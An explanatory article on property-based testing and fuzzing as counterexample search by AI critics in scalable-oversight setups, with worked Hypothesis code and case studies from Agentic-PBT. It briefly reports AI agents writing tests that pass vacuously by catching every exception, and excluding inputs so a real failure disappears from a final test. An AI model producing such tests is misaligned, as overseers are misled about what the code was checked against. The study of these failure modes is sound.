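# Fuzzing and property-based testing as counterexample search by AI critics

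## What a critic, a judge and a counterexample are

Property-based testing and fuzzing are methods of testing software in which a tool generates inputs, runs the program on each one and looks for failures. Fuzzing dates from 1988 and property-based testing from 2000. For most of the time since then, programmers have used both to find faults in their own or their colleagues' code, and AI models now use them too. A model reviewing a program can either claim that the program has a fault or search for an input that makes it fail and present that input, a difference that matters most to whoever has to decide whether the model is right.

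### Critics and judges

A critic is a model that looks for faults in a piece of work, here software. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether the critic's claim is right. Both roles come from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to give accurate feedback to AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Because researchers had no such systems to study, they have usually paired a strong model with a weaker one that stands in for the human. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, does this with two setups that are used throughout the field.

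In a debate, two models argue before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that two equally capable opponents would expose enough of each other's errors for a less capable judge to choose correctly. Kenton and colleagues gave each debater one of two opposing answers to a question, let them argue for three rounds, and had the judge pick an answer from the transcript. In consultancy, one model argues alone and the judge may question it. The experimenters assign the answer it defends, which is wrong half the time, except in "open" consultancy, where the model chooses its own.

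Software review fits proposer-critic debate, a variant of debate that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a judge rules on the solution. Because the critic is free to agree, its disagreement gives the judge some information.

How much information a critique gives depends on what the judge can do with it. A judge can't read all the code in a project of a million lines. Suppose a critic writes that the project's sorting routine loses data in some cases. The judge has to find the routine, follow its logic and work out which cases the critic could mean. A single such case confirms the claim, but the judge has to rule out all of them to dismiss it, so a false claim can take more work to check than a true one. Critiques written by models help human evaluators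 find flaws, but critics also hallucinate problems, as Elasky and colleagues note from earlier work. In their own experiments, some of the weaker judges summarized the critic's disagreement as testimony when they should have verified it.

An input on which the program fails is much harder to treat as testimony, because the judge can run it.

### Properties and counterexamples

The example from here on is a small faulty program, lightly rewritten from *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how well AI agents write property-based tests. The program sorts a list using quicksort. It takes the first element as the pivot, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and joins the results with the pivot in the middle.

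```python
# sorting.py
def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > pivot]   # fault: should be >=
    return qsort(smaller) + [pivot] + qsort(larger)
```

Any other element equal to the pivot is neither smaller nor larger, so it goes into neither list and disappears. On `[3, 1, 3]`, the pivot is 3, `smaller` is `[1]`, `larger` is empty, and the function returns `[1, 3]`. The function is correct on any list without repeated elements, so a programmer who tries it on `[5, 2, 9]` sees nothing wrong.

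A property is a condition that a program should satisfy on every valid input. For a sorting function, the natural property is that the output is ordered and is a permutation of the input, with the same elements the same number of times. Both parts are necessary. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that a quicksort that drops elements still passes a test that checks only the order, because an output such as `[1, 3]` is ordered even if elements are missing.

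They write the general form as

$$\forall x \in X: \; pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the program, $X$ is the set of all inputs one could give it, and $P$ is a statement about an input and the corresponding output. The precondition $pre(x)$ is true when $x$ is a valid input. The formula means that whenever $x$ is valid, $P$ holds of $x$ and $f(x)$. For `qsort`, the precondition is that $x$ is a list of integers, and $P$ is the sentence about order and permutation. The call `qsort([1, "a"])` stops with an error because Python cannot compare a string with a number, but the precondition is false for this input, so the formula holds for it whatever the function does.

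The variable $x$ can stand for more than a function's argument. *PROGRESS* (2026), a paper on searching for property violations in Java programs, says that the generated values may also build the object under test or determine which calls the test makes before the one of interest. A property of a database could therefore apply to whole sequences of insertions and deletions.

A counterexample is a valid input on which the property is false, meaning an $x^*$ for which $pre(x^*)$ is true and $P(x^*, f(x^*))$ is not. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, define it the same way for claims in general and apply the definition in two steps to wrong solutions for programming-contest problems. They first use a validator script to confirm that the proposed input obeys the constraints in the problem statement, then run the wrong solution and a known correct one on that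 input and compare the outputs. The oracle is whatever decides, as in the second step, whether the program's behaviour on one input is acceptable. It can be a reference program, an assertion in a test or a person looking at the output.

The formula is a "for all" statement, so a single counterexample makes it false, however many other inputs the program handles correctly. Passing inputs prove the property only if they cover all of $X$, which they almost never do. A function of two 64-bit integers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, which would take about $10^{22}$ years to test at a billion tests a second. The lists that `qsort` accepts have no maximum length.

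Passing tests provide probabilistic evidence that a fault is absent. If a fault shows on a fraction $p$ of the inputs that a test draws, and the draws are independent, then $n$ tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A hundred tests miss a fault that shows on 1% of inputs about 37% of the time, and one that shows on 0.1% about 90% of the time. But nobody knows $p$, because it depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the fault.

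In *QuickCheck*, Claessen and Hughes (2000) tested a function that inserts an element into an ordered list, and all 100 tests passed. But 49 of the lists were empty and 32 had one element, because a random list is much more likely to be ordered if it is short. Only 19 tests used longer lists, and it is easy to write a wrong version that passes the other 81. So a critic that finds no counterexample gives the judge rather little evidence that the property holds, whereas a valid failing input proves that it doesn't.

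A counterexample proves that a program and a property disagree, but somebody still has to decide which of them to correct. Claessen and Hughes give an example in which a programmer writes down a mistaken law, that reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the first followed by the reverse of the second. (The correct order is the other way round.) Their tool found a counterexample on its first test, with the lists `[2]` and `[-2, 1]`. The error was in the law, and the function that reverses lists was correct.

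### Property-based testing and fuzzing

Property-based testing is the practice of stating a property as code and checking it on many generated inputs. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) describes it as a combination of software testing with formal methods, the branch of computer science that states exactly what a program must do. An ordinary unit test checks one input. The assertion that the absolute value of 0 is 0, to borrow an example from *Teralizer* (2025), covers a single case of the property that the absolute value of $x$ is $x$ whenever $x$ is at least 0. Claessen and Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a module of about 300 lines for the language Haskell. The programmer writes a property as a function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck calls it on 100 random arguments and either reports success or prints the arguments that made it false. Other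 languages have since acquired similar libraries, among them Hypothesis for Python. A Hypothesis test of the sorting property looks like this:

```python
# test_sorting.py
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st
from sorting import qsort

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_qsort(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))   # ordered
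    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)                # a permutation
```

The `@given` line specifies the generator, the code that draws the inputs, which are lists of integers here. The two assertions are the oracle, and `Counter` counts how often each element occurs. Hypothesis draws 100 lists by default, and the second assertion fails when one contains a repeated number. Hypothesis then reduces the failing list to a smaller one that still fails, here `[0, 0]`.

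Fuzzing began when one of the three researchers behind the first study logged in to his workstation from home during a storm, and noise on the telephone line added stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed basic UNIX utilities. Barton Miller set the problem as a project for his graduate class at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in autumn 1988, and *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reported the results. The researchers' program, called fuzz, produced streams of random characters, and scripts fed these to 88 utilities, from text editors to compilers. On the six versions of UNIX that they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. They counted a run that ended normally as a success whether or not its output was correct. They could save each stream to a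 file and fix the seed of the random number generator, which made every crash repeatable.

Property-based testing and fuzzing differ first in their inputs. A property-based test's generator should produce only valid inputs. For a compiler or a database, these are well-typed programs or legal queries, which are extremely rare among random strings. Classic fuzzing uses no model of the program, according to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, Miller's page at UW-Madison, and most of its inputs are invalid. A program passes if it rejects them and exits normally.

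The two methods differ more in their oracles. A fuzzer looks for crashes and hangs, which nobody wants in any program, so Miller and colleagues could apply one criterion to 88 utilities without describing what any of them was for. According to *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024), property-based testing frameworks also feed random inputs to a program but detect violations of specified properties. Someone has to write these properties by hand, but they can catch wrong outputs from programs that end normally. In the quicksort example, the function returns `[0]` when given `[0, 0]` and doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would never report the error.

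Neither fuzz nor the original QuickCheck used feedback from the program to guide its search. QuickCheck makes its inputs larger as testing goes on, regardless of what happens inside the program. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which came later, mutates existing inputs, records which parts of the code each new one executes, and keeps those that reach somewhere new. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the feedback-driven techniques, whose successive inputs depend on one another, whereas a simple generator draws each input independently.

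The formula covers a fuzzer's work too, because "the program does not crash" is itself a property, with a precondition that every input meets. Since none of these differences is built into the logic, one can mix the parts, for instance by using a fuzzer to choose the inputs and a written property to judge the outputs. Naziri and colleagues suggest this combination after comparing tests written by language models with specialised fuzzers for compilers and databases. The fuzzers reached more of the code, and the models supplied properties that could reveal a wrong result.

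### What the judge receives

For the faulty quicksort, a critic that has done its work can hand over the following.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | For every list of integers, the output of `qsort` is ordered and is a permutation of the input |
| Input | `[0, 0]` |
| Expected output | `[0, 0]` |
| Actual output | `[0]` |
| Command to rerun it | `python -c "from sorting import qsort; print(qsort([0, 0]))"` |

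Real reports have a similar structure. Agentic-PBT, one of the tools that Naziri and colleagues studied, is a prompt that directs a coding agent to write property-based tests and report the faults they reveal. Its reports contain the failing test, the reduced input, a script that reproduces the failure and, where possible, a proposed fix.

The judge now has little to check. `[0, 0]` is a list of integers, so the precondition holds. The command prints `[0]`, which has one element where the input had two, so the property is false. The judge did not read `qsort`, and the check would have been as short if the function had been 5,000 lines long and called 40 others. Calling the function directly is slightly better than rerunning the critic's whole test file with the test runner pytest. Rerunning the file would also produce a failure, but the judge would then be relying on the critic's assertions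 to recognise it, whereas with a direct call the judge only has to look at the program's output.

The judge does have to accept the first row of the table. A function that returns each distinct element once, in order, is useful. If the documentation of `qsort` described such a function, `[0]` would be the right answer and the critic's report would be a false alarm, which is a failure caused by the test rather than by a fault in the program.

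## How a critic turns documentation into a testable property

A critic that read only the code of `qsort` could assume that dropping repeated elements is intended, state that as the property, and run a million tests without detecting the bug. The critic therefore needs to take the property from somewhere other than the lines under test, such as a manual, a comment, the way other code uses the function, or a docstring, which is the description that Python programmers write inside a function.

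Suppose `qsort` had the docstring "Return a new list with all items of xs in ascending order." The words "in ascending order" justify the first assertion in the Hypothesis test of `qsort`, and "all items" justifies the second, which the faulty version fails. The critic can quote the docstring beside its counterexample, and the judge can compare the two without deciding what a sorting function ought to do.

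### Kinds of property

Most documentation is less direct than that, but programmers have a few patterns for turning it into code. The table's last column gives Naziri and colleagues' names for the matching oracles, which they adapted from a 2015 survey by Earl Barr and colleagues.

| Kind of property | Example | Oracle family |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | `assert len(qsort(xs)) == len(xs)` | contract |
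| Round trip | `assert json.loads(json.dumps(x)) == x` | algebraic |
| Reference implementation | `assert qsort(xs) == sorted(xs)` | differential |
| Metamorphic relation | `assert len(qsort(xs + xs)) == 2 * len(qsort(xs))` | metamorphic |
| Model of a stateful system | `assert replay(Store(), ops) == replay({}, ops)` | contract |
| Does not crash | `parse(text)` | implicit |

An invariant is a condition that each call must meet by itself, like both of those assertions.

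A round trip applies an operation and then its inverse, and should return the original value. For example, `json.dumps` converts a Python value to JSON text and `json.loads` converts it back. The property needs a precondition because JSON allows only string keys, so `{1: "a"}` comes back as `{"1": "a"}`. Sorting has no inverse, so `qsort` has no round-trip property.

Comparison with a reference implementation is the strictest check in the table because it specifies the whole output. It requires a second program that does the same job, perhaps more slowly, and it can't detect a mistake that both programs share.

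A metamorphic relation connects the outputs of two calls whose inputs differ in a known way. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Agentic-PBT, gives the example sin(π − x) = sin(x). One can check this relation without knowing the sine of any number. Such relations are useful when nobody can say what the right output is. For example, a language model's response to a prompt has no single correct value, but it shouldn't depend on which other users' requests the server is handling. Naziri and colleagues' agent tested this property.

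In some programs, such as databases and caches, the result of a call can depend on earlier calls. In the table's example, `ops` is a generated list of insertions, deletions and lookups, and `replay` runs them on an object and returns what the lookups found. The model is an ordinary Python dictionary, which should return the same results as `Store` but has no disk files or locks that could go wrong.

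The last row has no assertion because the test fails only if the call fails. Maaz and colleagues recommend this kind of test for libraries with one or two entry points, such as parsers. Miller and colleagues used the same oracle on UNIX utilities.

Properties of the same kind can differ in how much they detect. Every correct sorting function satisfies `qsort(xs[::-1]) == qsort(xs)`, which checks that reversing a list doesn't change the sorted result. The faulty `qsort` also satisfies it, because it returns the distinct elements in sorted order regardless of input order. The metamorphic relation in the table fails on `[0]`, because `qsort([0, 0])` returns one element instead of two. Even the Agentic-PBT prompt's example invariant for sorting, `set(sort(x)) == set(x)`, would miss the fault on every list, because a Python set ignores repetition.

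### The six steps of Agentic-PBT

Vasudev Vikram and colleagues asked in 2023 whether language models could write good property-based tests. Their tool, Proptest-AI, gave a model the documentation of one Python function and prompted it for up to five properties, then for tests of them. They tried it on 40 functions from ten libraries. In the best configuration, with GPT-4, about 42% of the tests ran and passed, and the tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties, according to Maaz and colleagues. The model never ran its own tests. The pass rate is a good measure of the tests only if the library is correct, because a test that exposed a real fault would have lowered it.

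Agentic-PBT uses a prompt of about 290 lines written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and read and write files. Maaz and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on 100 Python packages. The agent keeps a to-do list and works through six steps.

1. Analyse the target. The user names a file, a module or a function, and the agent finds out which of these it is.
2. Read it. The agent collects signatures, docstrings and source code, and follows imports from the public module to the file that does the work.
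3. Propose properties. It looks for patterns like those in the table, giving priority to public functions with substantial docstrings and to properties that involve several functions. It also reads the code that calls the target, to learn which inputs the target expects.
4. Write tests. It turns the most promising properties into Hypothesis tests.
5. Run and triage. For each failure, the agent checks that it can reproduce it, that callers could really pass such an input, and that the code claims the property. If it finds a false alarm, it returns to step 4 and corrects the test.
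6. Report. It writes up each failure that it still believes in, classified as wrong logic, a crash or a breach of the documented interface.

In step 5 the agent also examines passing tests, in case they check nothing. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a run in which a test passed at first because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that caught any exception, including a failed assertion. After the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a fault.

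The function `numpy.random.wald` in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, draws random samples from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive numbers. According to the Hypothesis developers, the agent read the function's docstring, learned that both parameters must be greater than 0, and proposed five properties: all samples are positive, none is infinite or undefined, the output array has the requested shape, arrays of parameters combine correctly, and the same seed gives the same samples.

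The test of the first property failed. The agent's report gives a mean of 100 million and a scale of about 1.1 as the failing input. NumPy was subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and the rounding error was sometimes large enough to make the result negative. NumPy's maintainers confirmed the fault and accepted a different repair from the one the agent had sketched. The agent's version replaced negative samples with 0, which would have kept the inaccurate calculation and still returned samples that weren't positive.

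### Claims and valid inputs

Maaz and colleagues tell the agent to test only properties "that the code is explicitly claiming to have" in a docstring, a comment or the way other code uses it. A model can generate many plausible properties that no developer promised, and testing any of them could produce a false alarm.

A critic has to interpret documentation to decide what it claims. The agent knew from mathematics that Wald samples are positive, and its report justified the property by citing the docstring's statement that the function draws from a Wald distribution. That inference was good, but a similar one about `LookupDict`, a class in the web library Requests, was wrong. The agent concluded that the class should behave like a dictionary because of its name and because it inherits from Python's dictionary class. A user had made the same complaint in 2022, and the maintainer had replied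 that the class wasn't meant to behave like one.

The agent also misread `easter`, a function in the library python-dateutil that computes the date of Easter by one of three methods. It reasoned that Easter always falls on a Sunday and found that the Julian method returned 19 April 2480, a Friday. That date is a Sunday in the Julian calendar, which the method uses, but Python treats every date as Gregorian. The maintainers said the function was behaving as intended. A judge who knew only that Easter is a Sunday would probably have accepted the report, since the failure reproduced every time.

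The critic must also work out the precondition, which defines the inputs the code expects. Maaz and colleagues call a generator sound if it draws only those inputs, and complete if it can draw all of them. They tell the agent to prefer soundness when it can't have both, and not to try to cover the last 10% of valid inputs. An unsound generator produces failures that waste the judge's time, whereas an incomplete one misses faults without anyone noticing.

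For `qsort`, a generator that mixed numbers and strings would be unsound. One that drew only lists without repetition, `st.lists(st.integers(), unique=True)`, would be sound but would never find the fault. Preferring sound generators can therefore mean missing faults, especially when models restrict inputs more than necessary. The Hypothesis developers, who released a version of the prompt for general use, found that models tend to add needless restrictions, such as a maximum length for lists. Explicit instructions against this did not entirely stop it.

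Triage can narrow the inputs further, since the usual fix for a false alarm is to exclude the input that caused it. Naziri and colleagues found a case in which the excluded input had triggered a real failure. While testing `torch.fft.ifftshift`, which rearranges arrays, the agent reported a failure on calls with no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test no longer generated such calls and would have passed if rerun. Naziri and colleagues recommend evaluating an agent's reports as well as its final tests, and having agents record which inputs they exclude.

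### Ten programs in five domains

Vikram's and Maaz's groups had both tested Python libraries, where a test passes values directly to a function. Naziri and colleagues asked whether the approach also works on programs that take text written in the program's own language. They chose two databases (PostgreSQL and ArangoDB), two compilers (GCC and Clang), two pieces of system software (OpenSSH for remote login and cronie for scheduling jobs) and two engines for serving language models (vLLM and SGLang). The deep learning libraries JAX and PyTorch served as a control, because a test can call their functions directly.

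For the databases, compilers and system software, the researchers wrote one harness per domain, each in about half an hour with a language model's help. Each harness only ran the program and returned its output. The model wrote every property, generator and oracle. The researchers' only other change was to the 32 lines of the Agentic-PBT prompt for locating and reading the target. Each session covered a single documented feature, such as an SQL function or a compiler extension.

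They first compared Agentic-PBT with Proptest-AI on 30 features of each program. With Claude Opus 5, both tools cost about $2.20 per feature, but Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352 tests while Proptest-AI wrote 6,853. Agentic-PBT's tests still executed more branches of the code on seven of the ten programs, and on all ten when a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote the tests. Agentic-PBT had the advantage of reading the source code and running its tests, so this compares two complete tools rather than just two prompts. The researchers used Agentic-PBT with Opus 5 for the rest of the study.

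### From a manual sentence to a failing query

One of the tests concerns `nth_value`, a PostgreSQL window function. A window function computes a result for each row of a table, such as a seven-day moving average, from a set of related rows called the row's window frame. The *Window Functions* section of the PostgreSQL manual defines `nth_value(v, n)` as the value of `v` in the n'th row of the window frame, counting from 1, or NULL (SQL's marker for a missing value) if there is no such row.

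To check that sentence, a test must know which rows belong to the frame. Working this out in Python would mean reimplementing PostgreSQL's rather intricate frame rules. The agent used another function of the same server to avoid this. `array_agg(v)` collects the values of `v` into an array, and like any aggregate function used with a window, it works on the rows of the current row's frame. The n'th element of that array should therefore equal `nth_value(v, n)`. With `nth` and `agg` as the two results for a row, the oracle amounts to this:

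```python
expected = agg[n - 1] if agg and len(agg) >= n else None
assert nth == expected
```

The generator draws tables of one to nine rows, each with a sort key `k` and a value `v`. The keys come from only five numbers and NULL, so rows often tie. The frame is harder to generate because its two ends constrain each other. Crunchy Data's *Value Expressions*, a copy of another section of the manual, lists the options in order, from the start of the data to its end, and forbids a frame whose end comes before its start in that list. The agent's generator numbers the options and keeps only pairs in the right order. It then adds an `EXCLUDE` clause, which can remove the current row, or the rows tied with it, from the frame.

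Some queries may still be invalid, so the test discards any query that the server rejects. This avoids false alarms, but the test would also miss any case where PostgreSQL wrongly rejected a valid query.

The test failed on a table of three rows. Written out, the query is:

```sql
SELECT nth_value(v, 1) OVER w, array_agg(v) OVER w
FROM (VALUES (0, NULL), (0, 0), (NULL, 0)) AS t(k, v)
WINDOW w AS (ORDER BY k
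             ROWS BETWEEN 1 FOLLOWING AND UNBOUNDED FOLLOWING
             EXCLUDE TIES);
```

PostgreSQL sorts the rows by `k` and puts the NULL key last. For the first row, the frame begins one row later and runs to the end, so it initially contains the second and third rows. `EXCLUDE TIES` removes rows that tie with the current one, so it removes the second row, which has the same key, 0. Only the third row remains, and its `v` is 0, so the answer should be 0. `array_agg` returned an array containing 0, but `nth_value` returned NULL. PostgreSQL could put either of the tied rows first, but the expected answer is 0 either way.

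A disagreement between two functions proves only that at least one of them is wrong. Applying the manual's rules by hand to three rows shows that `nth_value` is wrong, and a judge can follow this without seeing PostgreSQL's source code. If PostgreSQL had computed the frame wrongly for both functions, they would have agreed and the test would have passed.

The project's own tests had not covered this case. Choi (2026) noted in a June patch, *Add EXCLUDE TIES window frame test coverage*, that the tests never combined `nth_value` with `EXCLUDE TIES`. For the related function `last_value`, they used the clause only with frames that contain the current row. The agent's generator chose among all the frames and exclusions, so it could reach the combination without anyone having thought of it. When Naziri and colleagues wrote up their results, PostgreSQL's developers had confirmed one of the study's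 nine reports and not yet ruled on the other eight. Naziri and colleagues do not say whether the `nth_value` report was the confirmed one.

### What the tests checked and what they found

Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 of the agent's 2,622 tests and classified each by its main oracle to see what kinds of property the agent chose.

| Oracle family | Share of tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 54% | A job runs at the times that a model of the manual page predicts |
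| Metamorphic | 21.3% | The schedule `@weekly` has the same effect as `0 0 * * 0` |
| Differential | 19.3% | `nth_value` agrees with `array_agg` |
| Algebraic | 3.5% | An operation followed by its inverse restores the value |
| Implicit | 1.5% | The program does not crash |

The contract example comes from cronie. In its configuration files, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day starting from Sunday, which gives Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual page and compared its predictions with the times that the program `cronnext` listed. For the schedule `* * * * */2`, `cronnext` also listed midnight on a Monday, which the judge can see is wrong without trusting the 92 lines. Cronie's developers confirmed all 13 reports they received from the study.

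The property came from documentation in 78% of the tests and from source code in 14%. For 5%, the classification found no written source. The LLM serving engines were the exception, with 56% from documentation and 38% from code. "Code" includes callers and other related code, so not all of these properties were copied from the function under test, but tests based on code are the most exposed to that mistake. Documentation isn't always enough to write a test, because a program's output may not reveal the documented behaviour.

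These shares are less certain than the decimals suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently classified 100 of them. The two models agreed on the oracle family in 82% of cases and on the source in 75%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the source was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The search for new faults covered 742 features and led to 180 reports to developers.

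| Domain | Features tested | Reports | Confirmed, new | Confirmed, already reported by others | Rejected | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 180 | 50 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| LLM serving engines | 153 | 66 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| Databases | 240 | 32 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| System software | 77 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compilers | 92 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 742 | 180 | 65 | 44 | 3 | 68 |

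Developers confirmed 65 new faults, at least one in each of the ten programs, and had fixed 23 of them. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a tool without a stated property would have missed. For example, ArangoDB's `SUBSTITUTE` function, which replaces all occurrences of one string with another, returned null instead of an empty text when given an empty text. The developers merged a fix the day after confirming the fault.

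A model might merely remember a fault it read about during training. The researchers therefore gave the agent no internet access and no project history, and counted a previously reported fault only if its first public report came after the model's training cutoff. When Opus 5 found a fault that was public before its cutoff of May 2026, they repeated the session with Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is January 2026, and applied the same rule. The 44 faults that others had already reported passed this check. They are real faults, and the model apparently found them itself.

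A language model had already discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers had read and reproduced every candidate before reporting it, so the three rejections don't imply a false-alarm rate of 2%. In the earlier comparison with Proptest-AI, two of the researchers classified 30 distinct, unfiltered failures of Agentic-PBT's tests and judged 9 of them real. The 95% confidence interval for the share of real failures is 17% to 48%, so even at the upper end most unfiltered failures were false alarms. Nobody reviewed the failures that the filtering model discarded, and some of them may have been real faults.

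### Comparison with specialised fuzzers

Compilers, databases and deep learning libraries already have specialized fuzzers, and Naziri and colleagues compared Agentic-PBT's tests with five of them, each run for 12 hours. The comparison used branch coverage, the number of branches in a program's code that the tests execute. On GCC and Clang, MetaMut covered the most branches, and Agentic-PBT covered 73% to 79% as many. On PostgreSQL, Agentic-PBT covered 85% as many as SQLancer, which checks for crashes and for one fixed relation between a query and the parts it splits that query into. On PyTorch, Agentic-PBT covered 1.1 times as many branches as FlashFuzz and 1.4 times as many as Centaur.

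The test conditions partly explain the difference. On the compilers and PostgreSQL, Agentic-PBT tested 30 features per program, while the fuzzers could exercise everything. On PyTorch, all three tools tested the same 50 functions. Each tool ran only once, and coverage includes start-up code that every test executes, so small differences mean little. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test would detect a wrong result.

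Crashes are the only failures that all the tools detect. In the two compilers, MetaMut found 23, GrayC (another compiler fuzzer) found 4 and Agentic-PBT found 4, none of which the other two had found. On PyTorch, Agentic-PBT and FlashFuzz found the same crash, and none of the tools crashed PostgreSQL. Agentic-PBT found its crashes without looking for them. For example, one of its tests compiled the same C function with and without `vectorcall`, an attribute that changes how a call passes its arguments, and required both versions to return the same value. When a parameter had the type `long double`, Clang crashed before there was any value to compare.

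## How random inputs are generated to break a property

A test can check the right property and still pass on a faulty program if its generator never draws an input that makes the program violate that property. PostgreSQL's `nth_value` failed its test only because the agent's generator drew tied rows and unusual window frames often enough for both to occur in the same input.

### Building a generator

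Programmers build generators out of smaller ones. Hypothesis supplies generators for basic values, such as integers and text, and generators such as `st.lists` that take another generator as an argument.

```python
numbers = st.integers()                        # any integer
lists = st.lists(numbers)                      # composition
ordered = lists.map(sorted)                    # mapping
nonzero = numbers.filter(lambda n: n != 0)     # filtering
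```

`map` applies a function to every value drawn, and `filter` discards values that fail a condition. Mapping with `sorted` turns every random list into an ordered one. A filter could also produce ordered lists, but it would discard nearly everything, because a random list of ten different numbers is in order only about once in 3.6 million draws. Hypothesis' *Generating the right data* advises using filters only to exclude rare cases, such as a name made only of spaces.

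Some conditions involve several values at once. The property that `(a // b) * b` equals `a` holds only when `b` divides `a`, and no filter on `a` or `b` alone can express that. For these cases, Hypothesis has the function `assume`, which abandons the current input if its condition is false. Hypothesis' *Adapting strategies* recommends `filter` where possible, because Hypothesis can retry a filtered value without regenerating the whole input, and can often replace a simple filter by drawing suitable values directly. The same page warns against leaving the test early with `return`, which Hypothesis counts as a pass even though the test has checked nothing.

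In the division example, the programmer can avoid discarding anything by drawing `b` and a quotient `q` and computing `a = b * q`.

### Related inputs

Hypothesis's built-in generators draw each value separately, which is a problem when one input limits another. Suppose a function removes the element at position `i` from a list. An arbitrary integer is almost never a valid position in an arbitrary list, so the generator has to draw the list first. Hypothesis provides `@st.composite` for this, which turns an ordinary Python function into a generator:

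```python
@st.composite
def list_and_position(draw):
    xs = draw(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
    i = draw(st.integers(0, len(xs) - 1))
    return xs, i
```

Hypothesis' *Custom strategies* uses the same technique to draw two integers of which the second is at least as large as the first.

The agent that Naziri and colleagues studied needed custom generators for most kinds of text input and for some Python functions, such as JAX's `pmean`. This function averages numbers over groups of devices, and every device must belong to exactly one group. A random list of lists rarely meets that condition, so the agent's generator drew a group label for each device and put devices with the same label together, which always gives a valid grouping.

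The agent tested two of Clang's built-in functions, which round a memory address up or down to a multiple of a given number, the alignment. Its generator drew five values: the alignment and size of an array, a position in the array, the alignment to round to, and the direction. Both alignments had to be powers of two, the size had to be a multiple of the array's alignment, and the position had to lie inside the array. Two integers drawn uniformly from 1 to 128 have only a 1 in 256 chance of both being powers of two, even before the other conditions are applied. The test checked that the rounding gave the same answer whether the compiler did it during compilation or left it to the running program. It failed on a two-byte array, where the address computed during compilation was reported as the start of the array but reading from it returned the second byte.

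### Sequences of calls

Some faults appear only after several calls in a particular order. Stateful testing generates the calls as well as their arguments. The programmer writes the possible operations as rules, and Hypothesis searches for a sequence of rules that makes an assertion fail. For a key-value store like the `Store` in the earlier table of properties, the test could look like this:

```python
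from hypothesis.stateful import Bundle, RuleBasedStateMachine, rule

class StoreMachine(RuleBasedStateMachine):
    keys = Bundle("keys")

    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.store, self.model = Store(), {}

    @rule(target=keys, k=st.text())
    def new_key(self, k):
        return k

    @rule(k=keys, v=st.integers())
    def insert(self, k, v):
        self.store.insert(k, v)
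        self.model[k] = v

    @rule(k=keys)
    def delete(self, k):
        self.store.delete(k)
        self.model.pop(k, None)

    @rule(k=keys)
    def lookup(self, k):
        assert self.store.lookup(k) == self.model.get(k)

TestStore = StoreMachine.TestCase
```

Each operation acts on both the store and an ordinary dictionary, and `lookup` compares them. The bundle `keys` holds values that earlier rules produced. Without it, `delete` would draw new random text each time and rarely pick a key that `insert` had used.

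Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* tests a small database in this way and shows what happens when someone deletes the line that removes values from the model. Hypothesis reports a program of five calls: create a key, create a value, save the value under the key, delete it, and compare. A judge can follow those five lines or paste them into a file and run them. (The error in that demonstration is in the model, so a critic that reported it as a fault in the database would be raising a false alarm.)

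A rule can have a precondition, such as that a connection is open, and Hypothesis then chooses only among the rules that currently apply. This works better than using `assume` inside the rules, which might produce sequences made up mostly of steps that do nothing. The programmer can also declare an invariant, which Hypothesis checks after every step. By default a sequence has up to 50 steps, but a programmer who suspects that a fault appears only after more steps can run fewer, longer sequences.

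### The chance of a hit

Since $n$ independent inputs all miss a fault with probability $(1 - p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of drawn inputs that trigger it, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 200 inputs, the chance of hitting the fault is about 87% for $p = 0.01$ and about 18% for $p = 0.001$. Reaching 87% for $p = 0.001$ takes about 2,000 inputs. For small $p$, using ten times as many inputs therefore raises the chance about as much as using a generator that hits the fault ten times as often.

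The faulty `qsort` fails on exactly those lists that contain a repeated number, because two equal elements always stay together until one of them becomes the pivot and the other disappears. For this fault, $p$ is simply the chance of a repeat. Suppose that a generator draws lists of five integers, each with equal probability from some range:

| Range of the integers | Chance that a list has a repeat ($p$) | Chance of at least one failure in 200 lists |
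|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 70% | over 99.99% |
| 0 to 999 | 1% | 87% |
| 0 to 9,999 | 0.1% | 18% |
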